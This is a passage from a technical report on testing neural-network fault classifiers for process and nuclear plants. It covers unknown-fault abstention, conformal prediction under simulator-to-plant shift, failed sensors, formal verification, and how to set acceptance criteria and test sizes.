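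3. For a new sample, use the fitted distribution to give each condition $n$ a number $\omega_n$, which is near 0 if the sample is close to that condition's average and near 1 if it is far away.
4. Move the corresponding part of each raw score $v_n$ to an added "unknown" output:
$$v'_n = (1-\omega_n)\,v_n, \qquad v'_0 = \sum_n \omega_n v_n$$
5. Apply softmax to the new scores.

In the cooling water example, the inflow has raw scores of 3, 6 and −6. If it is far from all three averages, every $\omega_n$ is 1, the scores for the listed conditions all drop to 0, and the unknown output gets a score of 3. Softmax then gives 0.87 for "unknown".

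When a steam line break was the unknown accident, the result depended on the activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. A network using ELU recognised 99.06% of the samples as unknown, while otherwise similar networks using tanh and ReLU recognised 89.38% and 37.77%. The researchers could not explain the difference, which did not show up in the ordinary test because all three networks had classified the listed accidents with 100% accuracy. When either of the other accidents was left out instead, every network recognised all the unknown samples.

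These results are probably optimistic. OpenMax has a setting for how many distances count as extreme, and the researchers reported the value with the highest average accuracy, which included accuracy on the supposedly unknown accident. They suggest that developers choose the setting by treating a known fault as unknown. This is sensible if the final test uses a fault that played no part in the choice.

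*Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) handles its threshold more carefully, fitting it on events generated from one random seed and then applying it unchanged to 440 events from four other seeds.

### Distance thresholds and operating modes

Most ways of abstaining compare a distance with a threshold. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) gives a simple version. The network converts each input into a list of internal features. After the classifier chooses a condition $c$, the software finds the distance $z_c$ from the new sample's features to those of the nearest training sample of that condition. An extreme-value distribution fitted for that condition gives the probability $G_c(z_c)$ of a distance no larger than $z_c$. The classifier reports $c$ if $G_c(z_c)$ is at most $1-\tau$ and abstains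 otherwise, so a smaller $\tau$ means fewer abstentions.

A sample can also lie between two known conditions without being far from either. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds for bearing faults. The classifier abstains if the distance to the nearest condition is more than three standard deviations, or more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest. The unknown faults in the paper are combinations of known ones, which a plant should test too.

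Reported scores can be very good when the unknown fault is distinctive. In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), a classifier for ultrasonic welding recognised every sample from a damaged tool as unknown and correctly classified 94% of the samples from known conditions.

Unknown faults are harder to recognize in a process plant because its normal readings change with its operating mode. The Tennessee Eastman process, for example, can make its two products in a 50/50 or a 90/10 ratio, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that flows, pressures and temperatures differ between such modes. Samples of the same fault can then form two separate clusters, and their average may lie in the empty space between them. A distance threshold around that average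 that is wide enough to include both clusters also includes the empty space, where an unknown fault could fall.

In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) avoid this by giving each condition one cluster per operating mode. They measure a sample's distance to the nearest cluster of the chosen condition, scaled by that cluster's spread in each direction. They trained classifiers on 13 conditions of the Tennessee Eastman process and tested them on those conditions plus one fault left out of training, repeating this for three different faults and six pairs of modes. The table gives accuracy on known and unknown samples together, averaged here over the six pairs.

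| Fault left out of training | Threshold on the highest softmax value | OpenMax | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss of one feed | 93.8% | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| Fluctuating cooling water temperature in the condenser | 83.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| A fault of unspecified cause | 71.8% | 57.4% | 97.8% |

The test set contained all the samples of the unknown fault but only a tenth of those from each known condition. If every condition started with the same number of samples, a classifier that never abstained could score about 57%. OpenMax was therefore close to useless on the last fault, although it worked well on the first. A developer who left out only the loss of feed would have overestimated how well OpenMax handles unknown faults.

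Li and colleagues compared their method with six standard ones. Averaged over all 18 tests, each standard method accepted more than half of the unknown samples as known conditions and rejected less than 2% of the known samples. Their own method accepted 1.28% of the unknown samples and rejected 1.12% of the known ones. They also tested it on a real heating and cooling rig with three states (normal, a blocked pump and a blocked pipe), where it scored 99.7%. Results for classifiers on real equipment are rare, but this one comes from a single small rig, and they trained the classifier on that rig's own data. ViM, one of the standard methods, averaged only 73.9% on the Tennessee Eastman process but scored 99.5% on the rig, so the ranking of methods changed between the two.

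The method needs the number of modes as an input, and it was tested only on modes in its training data. A plant should therefore also leave a whole operating mode out of training and test the classifier on it. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) includes such a test for a Tennessee Eastman classifier with 29 conditions. Without adaptation to the test mode, accuracy ranged from 67.0% to 88.5% across modes and averaged 79.2%. The classifier could not abstain, so on average it mislabeled the remaining samples, about a fifth of the total. In an unfamiliar mode, a classifier should either name the condition correctly or answer "don't know".

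### Reconstruction error

The software can use a reconstruction error instead of a distance. If an autoencoder rebuilds the readings $x$ as $\hat{x}$, the error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ is usually large for patterns absent from its training data. If the error exceeds a threshold, the system abstains, whatever the classifier's answer. The autoencoder must be trained on the listed faults as well as normal operation, because one trained only on normal data would reject the faults that the classifier can name.

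Some faults barely disturb the readings. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) tested a reconstruction-based anomaly detector on all 20 standard Tennessee Eastman faults and reported an average AUROC of 0.77. According to the paper, most studies leave out faults 3, 9 and 15 because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. Li and colleagues used none of these three. A classifier not trained on such a fault will most likely report "normal", and any distance or reconstruction threshold strict enough to prevent this will cause many false rejections.

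### Conformal prediction

The thresholds described so far come from fitted distributions or trial and error. Conformal prediction instead sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The classifier outputs a set of possible conditions, such as "pump trip or leak", and the set has a guaranteed minimum probability of including the true condition.

The developer keeps back $n$ labelled calibration examples that played no part in training and gives each a score for how badly the classifier did. A common score is 1 minus the softmax value of the true condition:

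$$s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

For an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $q$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new input $x$ contains every condition $c$ with $1-\hat{p}(c \mid x) \le q$. Its coverage, the chance that it contains the true condition $Y$, satisfies

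$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose nine calibration scenarios have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.24, 0.40 and 0.70. For 90% coverage, $k$ is $\lceil 10 \times 0.9 \rceil = 9$, so $q$ is 0.70 and the set includes every condition with a softmax value of at least 0.30. If a new scenario gets 0.55 for a pump trip, 0.41 for a leak and 0.04 for normal, the output is "pump trip or leak". An operator could check the motor current to decide between them.

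If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest. Otherwise, it is no higher than $q$, so the set contains the true condition. The assumption of a common source is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and new examples would not change their joint probabilities.

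Under the formula, a useful threshold needs at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, $k$ is greater than $n$ and the set has to include every condition.

Coverage is an average over all the calibration data. If nine in ten examples are normal, prediction sets containing only "normal" reach 90% coverage and miss every fault. Calibrating each condition separately solves this, but each condition then needs a minimum number of examples.

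The guarantee also applies only to the unit that the developer calibrated. Bùi's *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems* shows this on data from a real hydraulic rig, using classifiers that diagnose four components (a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator) in one-minute cycles. With separate 95% sets for each component, all four sets were right in only about 82% of cycles, close to $0.95^4 = 0.81$. They were right for ten cycles in a row in only 50–55% of cases.

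Bùi then calibrated on blocks of ten cycles, using the worst score in each block. Coverage of whole blocks rose to 97% for one type of classifier and 95% for the other. The first listed an average of 104 of the 144 possible combinations of component states, too many to be of use to an operator, while the second listed about 14. Developers should therefore report the size of the sets along with their coverage. A plant classifier would naturally be calibrated by scenario rather than by sample.

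The preprint warrants some caution because its only author used an AI system for code and drafting, and the text still includes a reminder that the human authors must check everything before submission. However, the main effect follows from simple probability, and the preprint's numbers are consistent with this.

Conformal prediction does not solve the problem of unknown events, because a set can contain only conditions on the list. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), on a classifier for railway equipment, treats an empty set as a sign of a new anomaly. This works only if the new event gets low softmax values for every condition. In the cooling water example, the inflow gets a softmax value of 0.95 for a pump trip, so the set contains only "pump trip". Empty sets also occur for known conditions. In Bùi's study, 8–10% of cycles had no possible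 combination of component states when each component had its own 95% threshold.

### Calibrating on the simulator and testing in the plant

Exchangeability fails when the calibration examples come from a simulator and the new ones from the plant. In the offset example from the previous section, the simulator's tank level was 0.60 and the plant's was 0.55, and the classifier compared new readings with the simulator's typical pattern for each condition. If the conformal score is the distance to the true condition's pattern, and 95% of simulated scenarios lie within 0.02 of their true condition's pattern, then $q$ is 0.02.

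A real pump trip lies 0.05 from the simulated pump trip, 0.01 from the simulated leak and about 0.21 from normal operation. The 95% prediction set therefore contains only "leak". Apart from noise, every pump trip in the plant will give the same set, so coverage for pump trips is close to 0%. More simulator runs would only estimate the wrong threshold more precisely. A distance threshold would not make the classifier abstain either, because the sample is close to a known pattern.

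*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes classifiers for kidney disease that were calibrated on one set of patients and tested on another. Coverage, the share of patients for whom the classifier's set of possible answers included the correct one, was 0.22–0.25 instead of the intended 0.90. Two of the classifiers almost always gave a single answer, which made them look decisive, but they were wrong for about three-quarters of patients.

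The loss of coverage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard measures of how much the data had changed detected a change in all eight tasks, but had almost no correlation with the size of the drop. Comparing simulator and plant signal by signal can therefore show that the coverage guarantee is in doubt, but probably not how much coverage remains.

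To try to restore the guarantee, *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the data expected in use. This helps when the plant spends more time than the simulator at, say, half power, but not when the same leak produces different readings in the plant and the simulator, because the relationship between readings and conditions has then changed. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) reports strong performance for bearing faults when the data distribution changed, but its guarantee also assumes exchangeability.

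The direct solution is to calibrate on plant data. A plant has plenty of normal records, which are enough to control false alarms. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual a new reading is compared with past ones. In its usual form, for an anomaly score $s$ and $n$ normal calibration scores,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n+1}$$

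An alarm at $p \le 0.001$ then has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, as long as the process stays stable. A change in power or a worn pump breaks that condition. This gives a detector a sound threshold but doesn't calibrate the fault labels. Calibrating 95% prediction sets for those labels would require at least 19 recorded real faults, or 19 of each kind to calibrate each fault separately, and few plants can have that many.

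Nuclear engineers also have little experience with conformal prediction. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reports no known earlier use in the field, but predicts that the method will become popular.

### Stuck, drifting, missing and noisy sensors

Instruments fail in a few typical ways, and a developer can imitate each by changing one signal in a copy of a simulated scenario. In the table, $x(t)$ is the correct reading and the failure begins at time $t_0$.

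| Failure | What the classifier receives after $t_0$ |
|---|---|
| Stuck | $x(t_0)$ for ever, or zero |
| Drifting | $x(t) + r\,(t-t_0)$, where $r$ is the rate of drift |
| Noisy | $x(t)$ plus a larger random error than usual |
| Delayed | $x(t-d)$, where $d$ is the delay |
| Missing | Nothing, or whatever value the data system puts in its place |

The case in the last row is easy to overlook because many data systems fill a gap with the last good value or with zero. The classifier then receives a stuck reading with no sign that data are missing.

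*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) sets out a good procedure, although its models predict future readings rather than classify faults. It inserts one sensor failure at a time, keeps the correct answer unchanged and compares accuracy on each damaged recording with accuracy on the clean original, so any loss must come from the failure. It also reports the worst case. For a classifier, the developer should run the same test on normal scenarios, where a broken sensor can cause a false alarm, and on fault scenarios, where it can make the classifier miss the fault or mistake it for another.

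Choi and Lee (2020), in *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, tested a recurrent network that distinguishes nine types of accident on a compact nuclear simulator. They used 453 simulated accidents that were not in its training data. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if the right accident had the highest softmax value from 200 seconds to the end of the test at 900 seconds. With healthy sensors, the network diagnosed all 453 accidents correctly.

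They then damaged one of seven sensors at a time in five ways: four kinds of drift (fast or slow, up or down) and sticking at zero. Average accuracy fell to 82.71%, but it depended heavily on the sensor:

| Damaged sensor | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Water level in the reactor vessel | 93.47% |
| Flow from steam generator to coolant pump | 93.20% |
| Pressuriser pressure | 92.98% |
| Water level in one steam generator | 87.55% |
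| Temperature in one coolant pipe | 83.05% |
| Containment pressure | 68.65% |
| Radiation in the secondary system | 60.04% |

The radiation reading is the main way to tell a steam generator tube rupture from other losses of coolant. But only 36 of the 453 accidents were tube ruptures, so missed ruptures can explain at most a fifth of the errors. Most of the errors must have been other accidents that were misclassified, probably because a false radiation reading made them look like ruptures. One sensor among 41 inputs was enough to cause these errors, so each sensor should be tested separately, and the results should list the worst ones individually.

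Choi and Lee also tried two repairs. A modified network that gradually reduces the influence of a missing reading restored accuracy to 96.75%. Estimating the missing reading from the other sensors restored it to 100% and took about nine seconds of computing. Both repairs require knowing which sensor has failed. The researchers rely on a separate detection system for this, which took an average of 140 seconds in earlier work. The estimates also depend on how readings vary together in the simulator, which may differ from how they vary together in the plant.

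Developers can also prepare a network for missing sensors by removing some at random during training. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), an event detector with eight sensors had an AUC of 1.000. When it lost four sensors, the AUC fell to 0.741 without this training but only to 0.982 with it. When it lost seven, the training made little difference (0.543 against 0.586) because the one remaining sensor did not provide enough information.

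Sensor failures are often linked to the event, but all of these tests assume that they are independent of it. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) points out that in experimental fusion reactors, the heat and electrical disturbance around a sudden loss of the plasma damage the sensors just when their readings matter most. A steam leak in a power station could also damage nearby instruments. The test set should include cases in which a fault also disables the sensors nearest to it.

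### Telling a failed sensor from a real event

Repairing signals can hide a real fault. Suppose the tank level reading in the cooling water loop starts to fall while every other reading stays normal. The level sensor may be drifting, or a slow leak may have begun. If the software treats this as a sensor failure and replaces the reading with an estimate based on normal operation, it removes the only evidence of any leak.

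*Identification of Abnormal Situations and Signal Failures in Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) criticizes earlier work for typically treating any odd reading as a signal failure and correcting it. The paper uses autoencoders to separate failed signals from real abnormal events and reports success on data from a compact nuclear simulator.

*Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) uses one neural-network filter for each sensor. The structure of the filters provides some mathematical guarantees that each one reacts to faults in its own sensor and ignores faults in the others. The paper tests the filters on a simulated vehicle and leaves faults in the process itself, the case that matters most here, for future work.

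Plants often have two or more independent sensors for important quantities, and these methods do not need to learn that redundancy. If one level reading falls while two others of the same level stay constant, the first sensor is almost certainly at fault. If there is only one sensor, a real leak will eventually affect other readings, such as the flow of make-up water, while a drifting sensor usually will not. Until then, the classifier could report "leak or failed level sensor", which is better than reporting either one alone.

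A failed sensor can cause a real event. If a controller uses a level reading that is stuck too low, it keeps adding water and the tank overfills. The operators then need to know about both the failed sensor and the high level. Changing a recording afterwards cannot reproduce this event, because the controller in the recording responded to the correct reading. For sensors that feed controllers, the developer has to insert the failure while the simulator is running.

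### Proving that a small change cannot alter the answer

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification covers all inputs in a region at once by mathematical proof. (This is narrower than verification in the engineering sense.) The developer picks a reference input $x_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and defines the region as every input in which no reading differs from the reference by more than $\varepsilon$:

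$$\lVert x - x_{\text{ref}} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The verification software then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the region. It produces a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that gets a different answer), or neither if it runs out of time.

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let $x_1$ be the drop in pressure and $x_2$ the drop in level. The network has two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

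$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$

The outputs are $y_{\text{trip}} = 2h_1$ and $y_{\text{leak}} = h_2$, and the larger one determines the class. For the reference input (0.8, 0.2), $h_1$ is 0.6 and $h_2$ is 0.5, so the outputs are 1.2 and 0.5 and the network classifies the input as a pump trip.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.4, so $y_{\text{trip}}$ is at least 0.8. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1.2, so $y_{\text{leak}}$ is at most 0.7. Since $y_{\text{trip}}$ is always larger, the network classifies every input in this range as a pump trip, which completes the proof.

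With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the same method gives a minimum of 0.6 for the trip and a maximum of 0.8 for the leak. This settles nothing, because the two extremes occur at different inputs. A more exact calculation is necessary. Both hidden neurons stay above zero throughout this region, so the difference between the outputs is

$$y_{\text{trip}} - y_{\text{leak}} = 2(x_1-x_2) - (x_1+x_2-0.5) = x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$$

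It is smallest at (0.65, 0.35), where it equals 0.1. That is still positive, so the answer cannot change.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the smallest difference is −0.1, at (0.6, 0.4), where the outputs are 0.4 for a trip and 0.5 for a leak. This input is therefore a counterexample. The exact limit is $\varepsilon = 0.175$.

The calculation was easy because neither neuron could switch off within the region. If a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, the software has to check both cases, and $m$ such neurons can produce up to $2^m$ combinations. This is the main reason large networks are hard to verify.

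### The 2019 power-system study

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied this idea to electricity grids, for the first time as far as they knew. Their networks, trained on simulated data, classify a state of the grid as safe or unsafe, mainly by whether it could survive the loss of a single line.

They turned each network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron with input $\hat{z}$ and output $z$ gets a variable $r$ that is 1 if the neuron is active, together with the conditions

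$$z \le \hat{z} - \hat{z}^{\min}(1-r), \qquad z \ge \hat{z}, \qquad z \le \hat{z}^{\max} r, \qquad z \ge 0$$

where $\hat{z}^{\min}$ and $\hat{z}^{\max}$ are limits on the neuron's input. If $r$ is 1, these conditions force $z = \hat{z}$, and if $r$ is 0, they force $z = 0$. A standard solver then looks for the smallest difference between the two outputs in the region, as in the hand calculation. If it is positive, the answer cannot change.

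The method found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network was 99.8% accurate on its test data, but changing each input by at most 0.5% made it classify one safe state as "unsafe", although the grid was still safe. The researchers retrained another network after adding 1,152 such counterexamples from the training data, and its accuracy on separate test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

Network size was the obstacle to verification. For a network with 17 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons, the solver had not produced a result after 50 minutes. When the researchers set 80% of the connections to zero and retrained the network, the solver took about half a minute and accuracy hardly changed. Verification software has improved since 2019, so the 50-minute run does not show what is possible today. Difficulty still depends on the network and the input region being checked, so a plant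 owner should ask for results on the network that will be installed. These should state the shares of test inputs for which the software found a proof, found a counterexample or ran out of time.

The input region needs as much thought as the verification software. If the verifier can freely vary every input of a network as large as the APR1400 classifier, it may find counterexamples that no plant could produce, such as a tank level that jumps while the water flows stay balanced. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis reduced this problem by adding a physical law, the balance between generation and demand. For their larger grid, they calculated how far generation could rise from zero before the network classified the state as safe. Adding the law raised the result from 59.4% to 65.2%, much closer to the true figure of 66.2%.

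A tolerance of a few percent covers noise and small calibration errors, but a stuck or drifting sensor can be wrong by much more. To cover these failures, the developer can let one reading take any value in its range and keep the others nearly fixed. In the two-input network, with the pressure drop fixed at 0.8, the classification changes from a pump trip to a leak once the reported drop in level exceeds 0.43. The classification therefore can't be proved to withstand a failed level sensor in this case, but the developer learns from the threshold exactly how large an error the network can tolerate.

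A proof shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the stated region, and that answer may still be wrong. For one network in the power-system study, the solver proved that the answer was "safe" for every state in which no input exceeded 32.7% of its range. Conventional calculations put the true limit at 31.7%, so the proven region included some unsafe states. The same could happen in the cooling water loop, where the offset in tank level makes the classifier report a real pump trip as a leak. A verifier could prove that this wrong answer would not change if both readings moved by 0.01 in either direction.

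## Setting acceptance criteria and deciding how much testing is enough

The plant owner should decide which error rates are acceptable in tests of recall, unknown events and failed sensors before anyone runs the tests, because an owner who waits for the results will be tempted to accept whatever the classifier achieved. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Each criterion should therefore be specific enough for an engineer to test, such as "names at least 97.5% of leaks within 15 minutes" rather than "reliable at finding leaks".

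### Working back from the hazard

The limits should come from a safety analysis of the whole plant, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend for computers in general in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt two established methods to machine learning. The first, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), originated in the chemical industry. A group of specialists applies guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to each function to find out how it could go wrong. For a classifier's messages, they might identify "no message", "late message", "wrong name" and "too many messages". The second, a fault tree, connects such failures to the harm they could cause, so that engineers can calculate how often each one may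 occur.

A cooling water loop with two listed faults will serve as an example. All the values are invented.

| | Pump trip | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection acts after | 6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Operators need, to confirm and respond | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Latest useful message | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First existing alarm | A few seconds | 12 minutes |
| If the classifier misses the fault | Operators diagnose it from the alarm, as they do now | Water escapes until the level alarm sounds |
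| If it names the other fault | Operators search for a leak and start the spare pump late | Operators start the spare pump, which feeds the leak |

The time available for a classifier to warn operators depends on the plant's layers of protection. In the chemical process simulated in *OperAItor* (2026), a worsening fault first triggers an alarm, then an interlock (an automatic protective action), and finally a plant stop. To be useful, the classifier's message must arrive before automatic protection acts, by at least the time operators need to respond.

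The table also shows that the classifier cannot give an earlier warning of a pump trip, so it can only help there by naming the fault. For a leak, it could give up to 12 minutes' extra warning.

Suppose that leaks occur once every two years and that the owner will tolerate one leak in 200 years that operators fail to correct in time. Without a useful message, operators fail in 20% of cases. With a wrong name they fail in 50%, because they start with the wrong procedure. With the right name in time, they always succeed. If $m$ is the share of leaks without a useful message and $w$ is the share with a wrong name, then

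$$0.5\,(0.2\,m + 0.5\,w) \le 0.005$$

Limits of 2.5% for $m$ and 1% for $w$ just satisfy this. If operators came to rely on the classifier and failed half the time when it gave no message, $m + w$ could not exceed 2%.

The 20% figure needs care because operators may fail on the same events as the classifier. Littlewood and Strigini point out that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, a mild leak that the network classifies as normal may look normal to operators. The owner should therefore measure how often operators fail in simulator exercises on the kinds of event that the classifier misses.

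The owner must also justify the tolerable level of harm. Dong and colleagues list several principles, including the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A French railway rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For a plant, that rule suggests comparing the classifier with the existing alarms and with a simple statistical detector such as PCA, which outperformed neural detectors in Blakely's tests. These comparisons cover detection but not diagnosis.

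Each scenario then needs a clear scoring rule. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which evaluates detectors of faulty sensors, counts any alarm before the fault begins as a false alarm. A classifier that reports a leak two minutes before the simulated leak starts should likewise get no credit. A correct diagnosis after the deadline should count as a miss. An answer of "don't know" on a listed fault should also count as a miss, since otherwise a classifier could avoid every wrong diagnosis by never naming a fault.

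### What a false alarm costs

False alarms take up operators' attention, and *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), a survey, adds unnecessary maintenance and shutdowns to the bill. A simple estimate of the affordable number per year is

$$F = \frac{N R B}{C}$$

where $N$ is the number of real events per year, $R$ is the classifier's recall, $B$ is the average saving from each event it recognises and $C$ is the cost of a false alarm. With 12 events, 95% recall, a saving of $20,000 and a cost of $200, $F$ is 1,140 a year, or about three a day.

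This result is too generous because it assumes that operators respond to the thousandth false alarm as carefully as to the first. If they start to ignore the messages, the savings also disappear. The owner should treat the result as an upper limit and set the actual limit at what the control-room crew will put up with.

*RESCUE* (2026) makes a similar calculation for detectors that interrupt a robot when it seems to be failing. For one detector, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was 1.01%. The detector's threshold was set without regard to that limit, for a nominal rate of 5%, and the rate on new data was 7.25%. A plant should therefore check whether its classifier meets the plant's own limit on data that played no part in setting the threshold.

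### The alarm load over a year

Blakely allowed a 0.1% false-positive rate, which gives about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds (2,880 a day). The same calculation applies to a classifier that reports a fault during normal operation.

Suppose the plant has 12 real abnormal events a year and the classifier detects all of them. It also produces about 1,051 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are true is

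$$\frac{12}{12 + 1{,}051} \approx 1.1\%$$

An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99% of the time. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%. At a rate of 0.1%, a network that decides once a second, like the one for the APR1400, would produce 86 false alarms a day.

The false-alarm rate alone does not determine the operators' workload. Blakely notes that some detectors give one score for a whole window of readings, and one network in the study produced about one score for every 20 produced by a detector that scored each sample. Operators may also see a series of false reports as a single alarm. The criterion should therefore limit the number of separate alarms per day or month.

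### Requiring several reports in a row

A common way to cut false alarms is to show a message only after the classifier has reported the same fault several times in a row. The benefit depends on whether one false report makes the next more likely. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, $D$ the number of decisions per year and $c$ the chance that another false report follows a false one. If each unbroken series counts as one alarm, requiring $k$ reports in a row leaves

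$$D f (1-c)\, c^{\,k-1}$$

false alarms a year. If the errors are independent, $c$ equals $f$. If they come from a disturbance that lasts a minute or so, $c$ might be 0.5.

The rule also delays real alarms. If the classifier recognises a fault in a share $r$ of samples, independently each time, the average number of decisions before $k$ correct reports in a row is

$$\frac{1-r^k}{(1-r)\,r^k}$$

The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.1% and one decision every 30 seconds.

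| Reports required | False alarms a year, independent errors | False alarms a year, $c = 0.5$ | Average delay, $r = 0.9$ | Average delay, $r = 0.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,050 | 526 | 33 seconds | 1 minute |
| 2 | 1 | 263 | 70 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 0.001 | 131 | 112 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 5 | Almost none | 33 | 208 seconds | 31 minutes |

If errors are independent, requiring a second report in a row before raising an alarm removes nearly all false alarms and delays the alarm by about half a minute. However, errors caused by plant noise are rarely independent. When errors persist, requiring three reports in a row still leaves 131 false alarms a year, and only 8% of alarms are true. A developer should measure how long runs of false reports last in real plant records before relying on this rule.

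Average delay can be a misleading criterion. With 90% recall per sample, the average wait for three reports is under two minutes, within the three minutes allowed for a pump trip. But about 5% of pump trips would miss the deadline, twice the 2.5% limit. Requiring only two reports reduces the share missed to 0.4%. A leak allows more time, so the software could require more reports before announcing one.

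The alternative is a stricter threshold. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second. Limiting false alerts to one every ten days would take a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations, which could hide slowly developing faults. The paper instead recommends checking whether a deviation lasts and how fast it changes. A plant will probably need both a stricter threshold and a persistence rule, because even with $c = 0.5$ and a rule requiring three reports in a row, the false-positive rate would still have to fall to about 0.009% to leave one false alarm a month.

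### How many scenarios support a claim

If a classifier misses a fault with probability $p$ in each scenario, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent scenarios without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same binomial formula for software failures. To support a claim that the miss rate is below $p$ at 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a classifier with a miss rate of exactly $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

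$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$ the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 scenarios. A similar calculation gives the number needed if the plan allows one miss.

| Claimed miss rate | Scenarios with no miss allowed | Scenarios with one miss allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
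| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The owner has to choose the test plan before testing starts. Suppose the classifier misses one fault in 299 scenarios and the developer then adds 174 more. If a classifier can pass with either no misses in the first 299 scenarios or one miss in all 473, one with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

A classifier that meets the 1% limit can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 scenarios without a miss. A classifier needs a true miss rate of about 0.035% to have a 90% chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer to the developer but takes more simulator time.

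Testing for false alarms should be measured in time rather than in number of scenarios. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of one a month, the chance of none in $T$ months is $e^{-T}$, which falls to 5% after three months. Three months of normal plant records without a false alarm therefore support a claim of fewer than one a month. The records should include power changes and equipment tests, and must cover a longer period if false alarms tend to cluster.

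### What counts as one trial

The formula requires independent trials, but samples from one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as in the bearing tests of Vieira and colleagues. Suppose a classifier is tested on 30 scenarios of 25 samples each, for a total of 750 samples, the same number per condition as in the APR1400 test. If it classifies them all correctly, counting each sample as a trial gives a miss rate below 0.4%. The defensible calculation counts each scenario as a trial and gives a miss rate below 9.5%.

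Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show how dependence can mislead an assessor. They study two-way classifiers that decide whether a vehicle should intervene, which are detectors in the sense used here. Under the usual assumption of independence, confidence keeps rising as the classifier makes more decisions without an error. If the assessor allows for some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A long run without errors might only mean that conditions stayed easy, and the same could be true of an error-free run during months of steady operation at full power.

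Simulator runs can depend on each other too. Repeating a scenario with the same settings adds no evidence, and small changes in noise add little. To get 299 independent scenarios, the tester should draw new values for the severity, speed, starting condition and noise each time.

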